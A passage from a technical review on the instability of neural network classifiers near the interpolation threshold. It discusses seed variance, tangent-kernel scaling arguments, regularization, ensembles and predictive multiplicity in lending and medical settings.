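The bound applies only to models that fit below the noise level, and for those it falls steadily as p grows, so it doesn't predict a peak. From p = n to p = 2n, it drops from 55ε to 39ε, while the variance of least squares falls from infinity to about the noise variance. Gamba and colleagues take their results as support for the theorem, and past the threshold their results do move in the same direction as the bound. However, they measured average steepness near training photographs, while the theorem concerns the steepest slope anywhere.

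*Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that Das and colleagues have extended the theorem from squared loss to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. Peter proves a version for models with several outputs, such as the ten scores of a CIFAR-10 network. He also describes a 2026 result by von Berg and colleagues that bounds the average distance to the decision boundary. For a classifier that fits n examples and comes from a finite set of eᵖ classifiers, with p at least n, this distance is at most of order p/(n√d).

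If p is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, this limit is 40 times higher at k = 64 than at k = 10. It is therefore consistent with the growth in margins that Somepalli and colleagues measured, but a higher upper limit doesn't imply that the margins must grow.

### What remains unexplained

These theorems limit slopes and distances, and neither gives the number of regions. A slope limit of L restricts deep swings, because the input has to move at least 4/L for a score to fall from +1 to −1 and return to +1. But a shallow dip just below zero can be arbitrarily narrow and still count as a region. To derive a fragmentation score, a theory would have to describe where the trained network's scores are close to each other as well as how steeply they change.

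The overall size of the weights doesn't easily explain fragmentation either, since it changes smoothly with width while fragmentation peaks. Mouton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the mechanism was still unknown. They suspect that fragmentation is closely connected to smoothness, and cite Teney and colleagues, who found that ReLU networks favor smooth functions before training, whatever their width, depth or weight size. That would mean training creates the many small regions of a near-threshold network. Gamba and colleagues leave open whether wide networks fit more smoothly because of their architecture, the optimizer or both.

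## Why narrow and wide networks give similar boundaries from run to run

Narrow and wide networks both learn similar decision regions each time they are retrained, but for different reasons. A narrow network can't fit the details of the training set, so its runs settle on much the same coarse solution. A wide network can fit the training set exactly in many ways, but training tends to find similar smooth ones.

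### Narrow networks share a coarse solution

In the width sweep with 20% label noise, a frog photograph had an 80% chance of keeping its label and about a 2.2% chance of getting each of the nine wrong ones. A network that can form only a few simple regions does best by following the majority, so it predicts "frog" around most frog photographs, even those with wrong labels. The majority label is the same in every run, which keeps the boundaries similar. The wrong labels could move the boundary in many directions, but they have little effect on a network that can't fit them one by one. Somepalli and colleagues found that networks up to k = 4 don't fit them.

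Least squares with fewer features than examples gives the same model on every run. A narrow ResNet isn't guaranteed to, because its loss can have many minima. Some of the high agreement between its runs may also be due to chance.

Runs that share a coarse solution also share its mistakes. Suppose two runs each label 60% of photographs correctly and agree on 85%. They can't both be right on more than 60%, so they give the same wrong label to at least 25%. Narrow networks can therefore agree closely from run to run and still be inaccurate.

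### How width steadies the fit

For wide networks, the best-developed explanation comes from Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*. Take a network with two classes and one output f(x), whose sign gives the label. A training step that changes the output on example x′ also changes it at every other input x. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly the two changes are linked:

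K(x, x′) = sum over all parameters θⱼ of (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ)·(∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ).

If two networks started with the same outputs and had the same kernel throughout training, their outputs would change identically at every step. They would end with the same boundary even if none of their weights matched.

The kernel depends on the random starting weights, but it combines contributions from many neurons, whose random differences average out. With h neurons in each layer, the kernel differs between seeds by order 1/√h and changes during training by only order 1/h. The number of parameters N grows as h², so the kernel's differences between seeds shrink as N^(−1/4), and Geiger and colleagues expect the differences in the final outputs to shrink at the same rate.

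To find how far the boundary moves, they divide the change in output by the slope of the output:

δ ≈ |δf| / ‖∇f‖.

A single network's extra test error, compared with the average output of many copies, grows as δ², because the first-order effects of boundary movements in opposite directions cancel when averaged over seeds. The extra error therefore falls as N^(−1/2), or as 1/h.

Disagreement between two copies should fall more slowly than the extra error as width grows. The inputs on which they disagree lie between their two boundaries, so the share of such inputs is proportional to δ itself and falls as 1/√h. Quadrupling the width would cut the extra error to a quarter but the disagreement only to a half. Two copies can therefore have almost the same test error as the best available average and still have noticeably different boundaries.

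Geiger and colleagues tested their argument on networks with five hidden layers that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. They used 10,000 training digits, each reduced to ten numbers, and trained 20 networks from different seeds at each size. The variance of the outputs peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell. They fitted the decline in extra error with a free exponent and got −0.42, reasonably close to the predicted −0.5. Averaging the 20 networks' outputs made test error almost flat beyond the threshold, so nearly all the benefit of extra width in this task came from lower variance between seeds.

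Geiger and colleagues present this as a scaling argument, not a proof. The argument assumes that the kernel stays nearly constant, but it changes substantially in networks that learn features. The argument also fails close to the threshold, where the outputs seem to grow without limit.

Wide networks may have a further advantage if most inputs are far from the boundary, because a small movement of the boundary then changes fewer labels. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which the average distance to the boundary increased with model size. The margins in the width sweep also grew, but neither measurement compares the boundaries of separate runs.

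### Random outputs at the start of training

Even infinitely wide networks can disagree if their outputs differ at the start of training. Whether those differences disappear with width depends on how the network scales its output. Suppose the initial output is a sum of m independent random contributions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying the sum by 1/√m, as in the usual tangent-kernel theory, keeps the standard deviation at 1 for every m. Multiplying it by 1/m makes the standard deviation 1/√m, which approaches 0 as m grows. The 1/m scaling also changes how the network learns, so the fixed-kernel theory no longer describes it in general.

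With the first scaling, training removes only part of the randomness. According to *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks* (2019), the predictions of an infinitely wide network trained on squared loss are an affine transformation of its starting predictions, meaning a linear transformation plus a fixed term. At the end of training, this gives

f(x) = w(x)·y + [f₀(x) − w(x)·f₀(X)],

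where y holds the training labels, f₀ is the starting output, f₀(X) lists its values on the training examples and the weights w(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹ depend only on the kernel. The first term is the same for every seed. The bracket is the starting output at x minus an estimate of it from the starting outputs on the training examples.

On a training example, the estimate is exact and the bracket is zero. Elsewhere, the bracket's variance depends on how similar x is to the training data. Suppose there is one training example, starting outputs have variance 1, and the weight w(x) and the correlation between the starting outputs at x and at the training example are both 0.9. The bracket then has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If both are 0.5, the variance is 0.75. Infinitely wide networks should therefore agree closely near their training examples and less closely far from them.

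Geiger and colleagues recognized this leftover variance but considered it negligible with their large training set. They also subtracted the starting output during training and saw no qualitative change in their results. D'Ascoli and colleagues derived an initialization variance that vanishes with width, but they assumed a starting output close to zero, so their result doesn't rule out variance from that output.

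The starting output can be removed without changing the kernel. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) describes keeping a copy of the starting network and subtracting its output throughout training and testing. Another method duplicates the neurons in the last hidden layer and gives each duplicate the opposite output weight, so each pair cancels at the start. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) proves that a related antisymmetric construction also preserves the kernel, and argues that a random starting function should lower accuracy because it is unrelated to the target.

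In theory, random starting outputs could make generalization much worse. For wide networks with ordinary random starting outputs, *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2024) derives a generalization error of at least order n^(−3/(d+3)) for n examples with d input dimensions. With d = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10 pixels, ten times as many examples would lower this bound by only about 0.2%. Real image classifiers improve much faster with more data, and the paper concludes that tangent-kernel theory may not fully explain their performance. For the same reason, the theory is not a safe basis for predicting how much seed variance remains in a real ResNet.

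The leftover variance also need not change many labels. If training raises the score difference between two classes to 5, leftover variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 will almost never change which class scores higher. It changes labels mostly where the scores are close, as they may be for many blends in a triplet plane.

### Comparing architectures

The architecture comparison by Somepalli and colleagues fits the idea that width steadies a network, but it is weak evidence for it. The table sets the agreement scores given earlier beside test accuracy, for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

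| Network | Test accuracy | Agreement on test photographs | Agreement on triplet planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-30 | not given | 96.24% | 86.61% |
| ResNet-18 | 95.30% | 95.96% | 83.74% |
| Vision transformer | 75.49% | 86.94% | 75.13% |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.04% | 82.55% | 66.51% |

The widest network has the highest agreement, but the four networks also differ in depth, accuracy and the operations they use. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the ranking, since the vision transformer is less accurate than the MLP-Mixer but more reproducible. Somepalli and colleagues trained a small six-layer transformer from scratch, so its scores may not be typical of large pretrained transformers.

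Comparing networks within one family is more informative. Somepalli and colleagues trained WideResNets with 28 layers and width multipliers of 10, 20 and 30. They report that wider convolutional networks seem to be more reproducible, and that the widest WideResNet had the highest reproducibility score of all.

Disagreement between runs falls less from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-30 than it would under the scaling argument. WideResNet-30 has roughly four to eight times as many channels at comparable stages. If disagreement fell as 1/√h, it would drop from 16% of plane points to between 6% and 8%, but it only drops to 13%. Differences in depth, feature learning, random training order and the variance left by the starting outputs could each account for some of the gap. The scaling argument may be right that disagreement falls with width in such networks, but it doesn't give a usable rate.

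Similar boundaries can also come from a shared architecture. ResNet, DenseNet and VGG are all convolutional and produced similar regions in the planes, although VGG has no skip connections (links that let a signal bypass some layers). The vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer produced regions that differed from these and from each other. In one plane, both consistently produced an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. A region that appears in every run may therefore depend more on the architecture than on anything visible in the photographs.

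### Agreement on wrong answers

Each copy of the vision transformer is right on about 75.5% of test photographs, so two copies can both be right on at most 75.5%. They agree on 86.9%, so they must give the same wrong label to at least 11%, which is nearly half of each copy's errors. For ResNet-18, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.7%, because it makes far fewer errors. These minimums assume that the average accuracies apply to the copies that Somepalli and colleagues compared.

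Label noise can make wide networks repeat errors too. Somepalli and colleagues kept the same wrong labels in every run, so two copies of the k = 64 network both learned them, placing each mislabeled photograph inside a smooth region of the wrong class. If both copies have the same region, they give the same wrong answer for any new photograph inside it, which raises the reproducibility score.

A different set of wrong labels would move these regions, so the agreement depends partly on the networks sharing a training set. It also seems to depend on useful structure in the labels. In the memorization experiments described earlier, networks trained on entirely random labels agreed on the training photographs but not on new ones. Fitting every label smoothly evidently isn't enough to make two networks agree on unseen inputs.

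### Tiny changes early in training

Even a change far smaller than a new seed can make networks diverge during training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen point in training and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on identical batches with identical image augmentations, so any later difference came from that change.

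They measured the difference mainly with the loss barrier. Given final weights θ and θ′, it is the largest value, over α between 0 and 1, of

loss(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − α·loss(θ) − (1 − α)·loss(θ′).

A high barrier means that blending the weights of two copies gives a network that does much worse on the training data than either copy. In that case, the copies have ended up in separate low-loss areas.

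At the start of training, changing the weights by 0.01% of their starting scale was enough to produce a large barrier, as was changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only changes as large as about 10% of the starting scale still produced a barrier. Reordering the neurons of one copy to match the other didn't lower the barriers, and the copies' internal activations also differed, so they had probably learned different functions.

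These results are consistent with wide networks agreeing on most labels. Somepalli and colleagues gave each copy entirely different starting weights, and two ResNet-18s still agreed on 96% of test photographs. A barrier measures how much worse a network with blended weights performs, not how often the two original networks give different labels. Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can perform differently on individual examples.

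This finding helps explain why agreement collapses near the threshold even when copies share the same starting weights. One different batch early in training is a much larger change than a single altered weight, so it can make two runs diverge. Different seeds therefore probably lead to different weights at every width, but in a wide network those weights tend to produce similar labels.

Width may also make training itself less sensitive. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider and shallower network with a similar number of parameters was the most stable of the ResNet settings they compared, though they changed width and depth together. They suggest that its training is closer to the infinite-width kernel theory. Even with a longer learning-rate warm-up, changes to this network at the very start of training still produced barriers.

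Pretrained networks can withstand much larger changes than randomly initialized ones, but more pretraining doesn't always help. On two language tasks, copies of the language model BERT had higher barriers when fine-tuned from the last pretraining checkpoint, after 2 million steps, than from either of two much earlier checkpoints.

### Unstable estimates for individual people

Some recent work seems to contradict the claim that wide networks are stable. *Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* (2025) reports that models with many more parameters than training examples give less stable individual predictions than simpler models, even when the data stay fixed. More data doesn't always remove the instability, and simple logistic regression becomes stable faster.

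Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, give detailed figures. They simulated patients with five measurements, of which three affected the outcome, and trained each type of model 100 times on 500 or 5,000 patients. For every test patient, they recorded the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of the predicted risks. The table gives the average width for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, in percentage points, when each run used a new training set:

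| Model | Parameters | 500 patients | 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 26.0 | 8.1 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 281 | 38.9 | 12.8 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 33,841 | 49.1 | 15.4 |

When only the seed changed, the ranges for 500 patients were 10.7 points for the smaller network and 13.7 for the larger one. Both ranges are only about 28% as wide as those from new training data, though Miller and Blume call the two effects comparable. If the predictions have similarly shaped distributions in both cases, the variance from the seed is about 8% of the variance from new data. This still matters to a patient whose estimated risk could be 38% or 51% depending on the seed. Logistic regression gave identical predictions on every run when fitted with a deterministic optimizer.

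The comparison varies more than width. The simpler model is logistic regression, which corresponds to the narrow end of the width sweep by Somepalli and colleagues, where they also found high agreement between runs. The two networks differ in depth as well as width. With 500 patients, the smaller network has fewer parameters than training examples, so it is unclear where it sits relative to the interpolation threshold.

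The larger network has more parameters than training examples, but it probably didn't interpolate its training data. Miller and Blume penalized large weights, and the outcome for a patient with a 45% risk is almost random, so fitting every outcome would mean memorizing a lot of noise. A network that had done this would probably have performed considerably worse on the test data. The larger network's test accuracy was 73.0%, close to logistic regression's 73.4%, and its test loss was only slightly higher. Its instability is therefore not good evidence about wide networks that interpolate their data.

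The tasks also differ. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs, and a person can identify the class of most of them. The simulated patient data have far fewer examples, and even a perfect model would often be wrong about individual outcomes, so the data leave many risk estimates plausible.

The choice of measure also affects how unstable the models look. A range of 13.7 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points if predictions are roughly normal. For a patient with an average predicted risk of 45% and a decision threshold of 53%, about 1.1% of runs would predict a risk above the threshold, and two random runs would give different decisions about 2% of the time. With new training data, the standard deviation is about 12.5 points, and two runs would differ 39% of the time. A measure of label agreement, like the reproducibility score, would show very little instability in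 the first case.

Miller and Blume found a similar separation in data from a trial of heart attack patients, where about 7% died within 30 days. The networks' risk estimates varied most for high-risk patients, but these estimates were far above the 7% decision threshold, so many of the changes didn't alter a decision.

*Empirical Evidence of the Hidden Costs of Overparameterization* uses a stricter measure, the share of individuals whose decision changes at all across the training runs. For the patient with a 1.1% chance of crossing the threshold on each run, the chance of at least one crossing in 100 runs is 67%, although two random runs differ only 2% of the time. Only the 67% figure grows with the number of runs, so the two can't be compared directly.

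The two bodies of work therefore don't contradict each other. Wide image classifiers give more repeatable labels than those near the interpolation threshold, and flexible models trained on small, noisy datasets give less repeatable risk estimates than logistic regression. A direct test would be to train networks of many widths on the patient data, with and without the penalty on large weights, and measure risk ranges and decision changes for the same people.

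## Training choices that weaken, move or remove the instability

If small singular values and random seeds cause the instability at the threshold, a training choice that limits the effect of either should reduce it. Researchers have tested weight penalties, early stopping and ensembles on models of many sizes, including some near the threshold, but mostly measured test error rather than agreement between runs. Studies of optimizers, distillation and learning rates did compare decision regions, but only in networks of standard size, well away from the threshold.

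### Penalizing large weights

Ridge regression minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weights. Along a direction of feature space with singular value s, ordinary least squares returns the true weight plus noise divided by s. Ridge multiplies that whole result by s²/(s² + λ), so the variance from label noise changes from

σ²/s² to σ²s²/(s² + λ)².

The first expression grows without limit as s approaches zero. The second never exceeds σ²/(4λ), the value it takes when s² = λ.

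In the earlier case with two training examples, the smaller singular value was about 0.07, so least squares multiplies the noise variance along that direction by about 200. A penalty of λ = 0.1 cuts this factor to 0.45, while the factor along the other direction only falls from 0.50 to 0.45. But the penalized fit keeps just 5% of any true signal along the weak direction.

Ridge shrinks signal and noise along a direction by the same factor, so it doesn't make any single direction more reliable. It helps by reducing the influence of unreliable directions on the total score. Suppose an input has equal components along a strong and a weak direction, only the strong one carries signal (with weight 1), and the label noise has standard deviation 0.1. Without a penalty, the score's mean is about 0.7 times its standard deviation, and models fitted to two noisy sets of labels disagree on the input's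 class 37% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the ratio is about 10 and the models almost never disagree. Ridge would not help with an input whose class depends only on the weak direction.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, worked out the best penalty for independent, normally distributed features. It is λ = pσ²/‖β‖², whatever the number of examples, and it gives an expected error (beyond the noise in new labels) equal to the average of

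Σ σ²/(s² + λ), summed over all p directions.

A new training example can raise the singular values but never lower them, so every term in the sum falls or stays the same. With the best penalty or any larger one, more data therefore never hurts on average. Larger models also provably never do worse when each model sees a random projection of the inputs and uses the best penalty for its size.

One of their examples has 500 features, σ = 0.5 and true weights of length 1, so the best λ is 125. The least-squares column below follows from the formulas given earlier, and the ridge column from a standard approximation for large random matrices:

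| Training examples | Error of least squares | Error of ridge with λ = 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 490 | 14 | 0.40 |
| 510 | 14 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

The guarantee depends on the assumptions about the data. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues give a counterexample with two kinds of input. The common kind always has the label 1, and the other 2% of the data is labelled +20 or −20 at random. The expected error of tuned ridge rises from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. The increase is tiny and the problem is artificial. In simulations with normally distributed features of unequal variance, tuned ridge still improved steadily with more data, and Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that it always does for such features.

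They also tested penalties on image classifiers. With random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing photographs, error peaked when the penalty was too small and fell steadily when it was tuned, whether they varied the number of examples or the number of features. On CIFAR-100, they trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths for a million steps without adding label noise. Networks with little or no weight decay (the equivalent penalty for neural networks) showed double descent, while the error of networks with tuned weight decay fell almost steadily as width increased.

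The CIFAR-100 experiment is good evidence that a penalty can remove the error peak in real networks, but not that it does so by damping small singular values. Weight decay can also stop a network from fitting its hardest examples. This would lower the network's effective model complexity and move the threshold to a larger width, so a network near the threshold without the penalty might be below it with the penalty. The best penalty also varied with width, so a weight-decay setting copied from a network of another size may not remove the peak.

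### Stopping early

Early stopping has a similar effect in least squares, because gradient descent learns slowly along weak directions. Starting from zero, with a step size η, it has learned a share

1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

of the final weight along each direction after t steps. In the two-example case with η = 0.5, ten steps are enough to learn almost all of the weight along the strong direction but only 2.5% along the weak one. Learning 95% of the latter takes about 1,200 steps. After ten steps, the fit multiplies the noise variance along the weak direction by 0.12 instead of 200.

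*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) describes the hypothesis that a deep network's effective model complexity increases with training time. If so, a network that stops training early enough should never reach the threshold. Measurements of test error agree with this. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), *Deep Double Descent* found that with early stopping the peak was weaker and no network of any size did worse with more data.

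Early stopping can fail, however, if training stops at the wrong time. A wide network can pass through the peaks in test error and sharpness that Gamba and colleagues saw during training, so stopping just as the training error approaches zero could leave it at the peaks that early stopping is meant to avoid. Choosing the stopping point by error on held-out data should prevent this, since that error is high near the peak. This may not make two runs agree, because they can stop at equally accurate points and still have different decision boundaries.

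### Adding data

Adding data to a model of fixed size can bring it back to the threshold, and *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines why this happens in least squares. In the 500-feature example above, least squares reaches its lowest error below the threshold at about 250 examples. Each added example reduces the bias but also brings the smallest singular value closer to zero, and past 250 examples the second effect is larger. The model needs about 670 examples to improve on its error at 250.

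Making a model larger along with its dataset can keep it past the threshold. Tuned ridge regularization avoids the instability without a larger model, at least where the theorem applies, and early stopping seems to avoid it in deep networks.

### Averaging several runs

An ensemble reduces seed variance. Averaging the scores of K runs that differ only in their seeds leaves the mean score difference m unchanged and divides its standard deviation s by √K. For an input with m/s = 0.5, two single runs disagree 43% of the time. With K = 16 the ratio rises to 2, and two separately trained ensembles disagree 4% of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly as m/s shrinks, so an input with m/s = 0.1 needs 400 runs to reach a ratio of 2.

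An ensemble can't remove an error that its runs share. If the mean score favors the wrong class with m/s = 0.5, a single run is wrong 69% of the time and an ensemble of 16 is wrong 98% of the time. Averaging makes the answer more repeatable whether or not it is right. The mean score also depends on the training set, and averaging over seeds doesn't reduce the variation due to the training set alone.

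Adlam and Pennington calculated what averaging removes in the random-feature model. They considered kₚ seeds and k_D independently drawn training sets, with one model for every combination. Averaging all the models changes the components of the error as follows:

| Component of the error | Effect of averaging |
|---|---|
| Bias | unchanged |
| Seed alone | divided by kₚ |
| Inputs alone, inputs × noise | divided by k_D |
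| Seed × inputs, seed × inputs × noise | divided by kₚ·k_D |

The last row contains the two terms that grow without limit at the threshold, so more seeds or training sets will lower the peak. In the exact theory, a finite ensemble can't remove the peak completely, because an infinite variance divided by any finite number is still infinite. In simulations with a very small ridge penalty, the peak was finite and fell as the number of seeds or training sets increased.

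For a fixed number of models, the best split makes k_D/kₚ equal to the variance from the data alone divided by the variance from the seed alone. If the data variance is four times the seed variance, for example, 16 models should consist of 2 seeds on each of 8 training sets. Adlam and Pennington find that extra seeds are usually the better use of computing power for narrow models and extra training sets for wide ones. They assume that each training set is a fresh sample, but few people have several fresh samples. In practice, bagging resamples a single dataset, so the training sets share many examples.

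*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, by Cheng and Spiegel, has the best test on neural networks near the threshold. They trained five-layer convolutional networks of widths 1 to 64 on CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% of the labels with random classes. They used SGD for 200,000 steps without weight decay and ran 64 seeds at each width, all with the same wrong labels.

Single runs showed the usual peak in test error, and the peak shrank as the ensembles grew. For ensembles of 32 and 64 runs, error fell steadily with width. Between widths 8 and 10, the error of a single run increased, but the error of an ensemble decreased once the ensemble had at least 32 runs. This supports the view that much of the peak comes from errors that differ between seeds. However, ensembles this large require a lot of training for a modest network, and making the network wider is an alternative.

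The peak was more persistent when Cheng and Spiegel replaced every label with a random one. A peak in cross-entropy loss remained even when they averaged all 16 seeds at each width. Besides differing in label noise, the other test measured classification error and used ensembles of up to 64, so the remaining peak doesn't show that a larger ensemble would fail to remove it.

A rough calculation suggests why 16 runs may be too few. Suppose each run puts nearly all its probability on one of the ten classes, chosen independently at random. The chance that all 16 runs miss a given test label is 0.9¹⁶, about 19%, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes giving the correct label almost no probability. With 64 runs, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

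Cheng and Spiegel trained the eight-run ensembles mentioned earlier with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent. In theory, this samples many plausible sets of weights from a distribution determined by the data and a prior, instead of searching for one best fit. With entirely random labels and width 14, a single SGD run had an average loss of 8.66, equivalent to giving each test label a probability of about 0.02%. The Langevin ensemble had a loss of 2.303, the same as giving all ten classes equal probability, which is the best possible prediction when the labels are random.

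The Langevin ensemble's improvement comes from a form of regularization as well as averaging, because the prior penalizes large weights and the added noise can keep a network from fitting its training labels exactly. Running four of the chains for longer or with smaller steps changed the ensemble's loss by at most 0.019, but Cheng and Spiegel caution that this doesn't prove the chains had converged. They didn't compare one ensemble's labels with another's, so the 4% disagreement calculated above remains a prediction.

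### Optimizers in standard-size networks

Somepalli and colleagues compared three ways of training four networks on clean CIFAR-10 labels. Besides Adam and SGD, they used SGD with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbors also have a low loss. Each cell gives agreement between runs on triplet planes, followed by test accuracy:

| Network | Adam | SGD | SGD with SAM |
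|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% / 93.04% | 83.74% / 95.30% | 87.22% / 95.68% |
| VGG | 81.19% / 92.87% | 80.92% / 93.13% | 84.21% / 93.90% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% / 82.22% | 66.51% / 82.04% | 68.06% / 82.18% |
| Vision transformer | 69.55% / 70.89% | 75.13% / 75.49% | 75.19% / 74.72% |

SAM gives the highest agreement for all four networks. For ResNet-18, it reduces disagreement from 16.3% of plane points with SGD alone to 12.8%. For the vision transformer, the gain over SGD is only 0.06 percentage points, too small to mean much. Somepalli and colleagues also conclude that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam, but this is true of only two of the four networks.

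They suggest that SAM regularizes more strongly than the other optimizers. If that regularization worked like a ridge penalty, it would also help at the threshold, but these networks are a poor test of that because they were of standard size and were trained without added label noise. The width sweep is worth repeating with SAM to see whether the drop in agreement shrinks, moves to another width or stays where it is.

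### Distillation and mixup

In distillation, a "student" network learns from the outputs of a trained "teacher" instead of only from the original labels. Somepalli and colleagues compared students with ordinarily trained networks that had the same architecture and starting weights. In almost every combination of student and teacher architectures, the student agreed with the teacher more than the ordinarily trained network did.

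This makes sense because a teacher's class probabilities contain information about nearby boundaries that a single label lacks. Training students on the same teacher might also make separate runs more alike. If two students each agree with the teacher on 90% of points, they must agree with each other on at least 80%. But the experiment measured agreement between student and teacher, not between students, and it didn't use networks near the interpolation threshold. If the teacher is unstable, its students might also copy boundaries that would be different with another teacher.

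Somepalli and colleagues found that mixup changed the decision regions only slightly, even though it seems a more direct way to stabilize triplet planes. The blended pairs it trains on are exactly the points along the edges of the triangle. A ResNet-18 trained with mixup agreed with one trained without it on 77.4% of plane points, compared with 83.7% for two networks trained without it. For the vision transformer, the figures were 80.8% and 75.1%, so there is no consistent pattern. These comparisons don't show whether two networks that both use mixup would agree better.

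### Learning rate, batch size and region counts

Li and colleagues studied how training settings affect the number of decision regions, but not whether the same regions appear in repeated runs. They trained ResNet-18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay. They mainly looked for regions along straight lines between pairs of training photographs, rather than on planes, checking 200 points on each of 100 lines.

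Networks trained with larger learning rates or smaller batches had fewer regions. Mixup and random crops and flips also reduced the number of regions in ResNet-18. The number of regions correlated with the generalization gap at 0.98 within each architecture and 0.93 across all three. Correlations were similar for other networks and datasets, although some were weaker, such as 0.78 for VGG-19 on ImageNet.

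The number of regions correlates positively with the generalization gap only late in training. For ResNet-18, the count averaged over the settings barely changed, from 3.14 regions per line after 20 passes through the data to 3.26 after 200, but its correlation with the gap went from −0.53 to 0.98. A low region count early in training is therefore weak evidence of how well a network will generalize.

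To explain the effect of the learning rate, Li and colleagues analyze a two-layer ReLU network in three steps. First, each neuron can switch on or off at most once along a straight line, and every extra change of label needs a neuron to switch, so a line can't have many more regions than there are active neurons at its two ends. Second, more active neurons make the training loss curve more sharply as the weights change. Third, gradient descent with learning rate η tends to settle where that curvature is about 2/η, an observation known as the edge of stability, which they take as an assumption. Together, these give

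average regions per line ≤ O(N/(r²η)),

for N training examples whose inputs all have length at least r. A larger learning rate allows less curvature, hence fewer active neurons and fewer regions.

The bound is far above the measured counts. With N = 50,000, η = 0.1 and r² = 3,072 (typical of standardized CIFAR-10 pixels), the constants in the proof give a limit of about 650 regions per line, while the ResNet-18s had about three. The proof also assumes squared loss and full-batch gradient descent, so it doesn't explain the effect of batch size.

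The bound doesn't depend on width, and Li and colleagues didn't vary width, so their result can't explain why the number of regions peaks at one width. Somepalli and colleagues found that sharp peak using the same learning rate for every network in their sweep. A larger learning rate might lower the whole curve, including the peak, but Mouton and colleagues started from a rate ten times higher and still found a peak, so a moderate increase isn't enough to remove it.

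## What the instability means for trusting a model

A classifier near the interpolation threshold can score well on a test set and still be a poor basis for decisions about individual cases. Suppose a lender uses one to approve loans. It might approve an applicant whom a copy trained from another seed would reject, and it might reject the same applicant if their stated income were slightly different. If the lender retrains the model, an audit of the old version may not apply to the new one. Test accuracy doesn't reveal these problems, because it comes from a single run and doesn't record which applicants the errors affect.

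Two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 0% to 20% of cases. Out of 1,000 applicants, each model gets 100 wrong. If both make the same 100 mistakes, they never disagree. If their mistakes don't overlap, they disagree on 200 applicants. With independent errors, they would both be wrong on 10 applicants and disagree on 180, which is close to the maximum.

### Equally accurate models that decide differently

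Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same cases. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) explain in *Model Multiplicity* that it can come from almost any choice a developer makes, including the input features, training examples, model type and random starting weights. Instability near the interpolation threshold is only one possible cause, so finding multiplicity doesn't show that a model is near the threshold.

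Multiplicity makes individual decisions hard to justify. A lender can't defend a rejection by pointing to its model's accuracy if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody thought about, from deliberate lotteries. A default random seed is usually an arbitrary choice. Creel and Hellman think arbitrariness is a problem only when many institutions use the same algorithm and shut the same person out everywhere. On that view, it may be better if lenders' models disagree, since a rejected applicant can try elsewhere. The argument is weaker in medicine, where a patient often gets only one diagnosis.

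A fairness audit may not detect multiplicity. *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) shows that a large enough set of models can all be perfectly fair by a group-level measure while every person gets conflicting predictions from them. For example, suppose 20 models each misclassify a different 5% of people, and each model is equally accurate for two groups. Each person then gets a wrong answer from one model and a right answer from the other 19. A retrained model could therefore pass the same audit as the original and still give many people different predictions.

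Predictive churn is the share of cases whose prediction changes when a developer replaces one model with another. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues point out in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) that replacing a 90% accurate model with a 91% accurate one can change anything from 1% to 19% of predictions. The churn is 1% if the new model only corrects old errors, and 19% if it corrects all of them but makes new errors on another 9% of cases.

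They also tested whether a developer could foresee these changes by training several similar models before release. The cases on which those models disagreed often included most of the cases whose predictions changed after an update to the training data. Comparing models before release can therefore give some warning of churn. Their analysis compares models with similar performance and doesn't depend on where those models are relative to the interpolation threshold.

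### Studies of medical images, patients and molecules

In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its final layer and trained 50 copies that differed only in that layer's random starting weights. In the main experiments, the share of test images on which the copies did not all make the same prediction ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. An image counts toward this share even if only one of the 50 copies differs from the rest.

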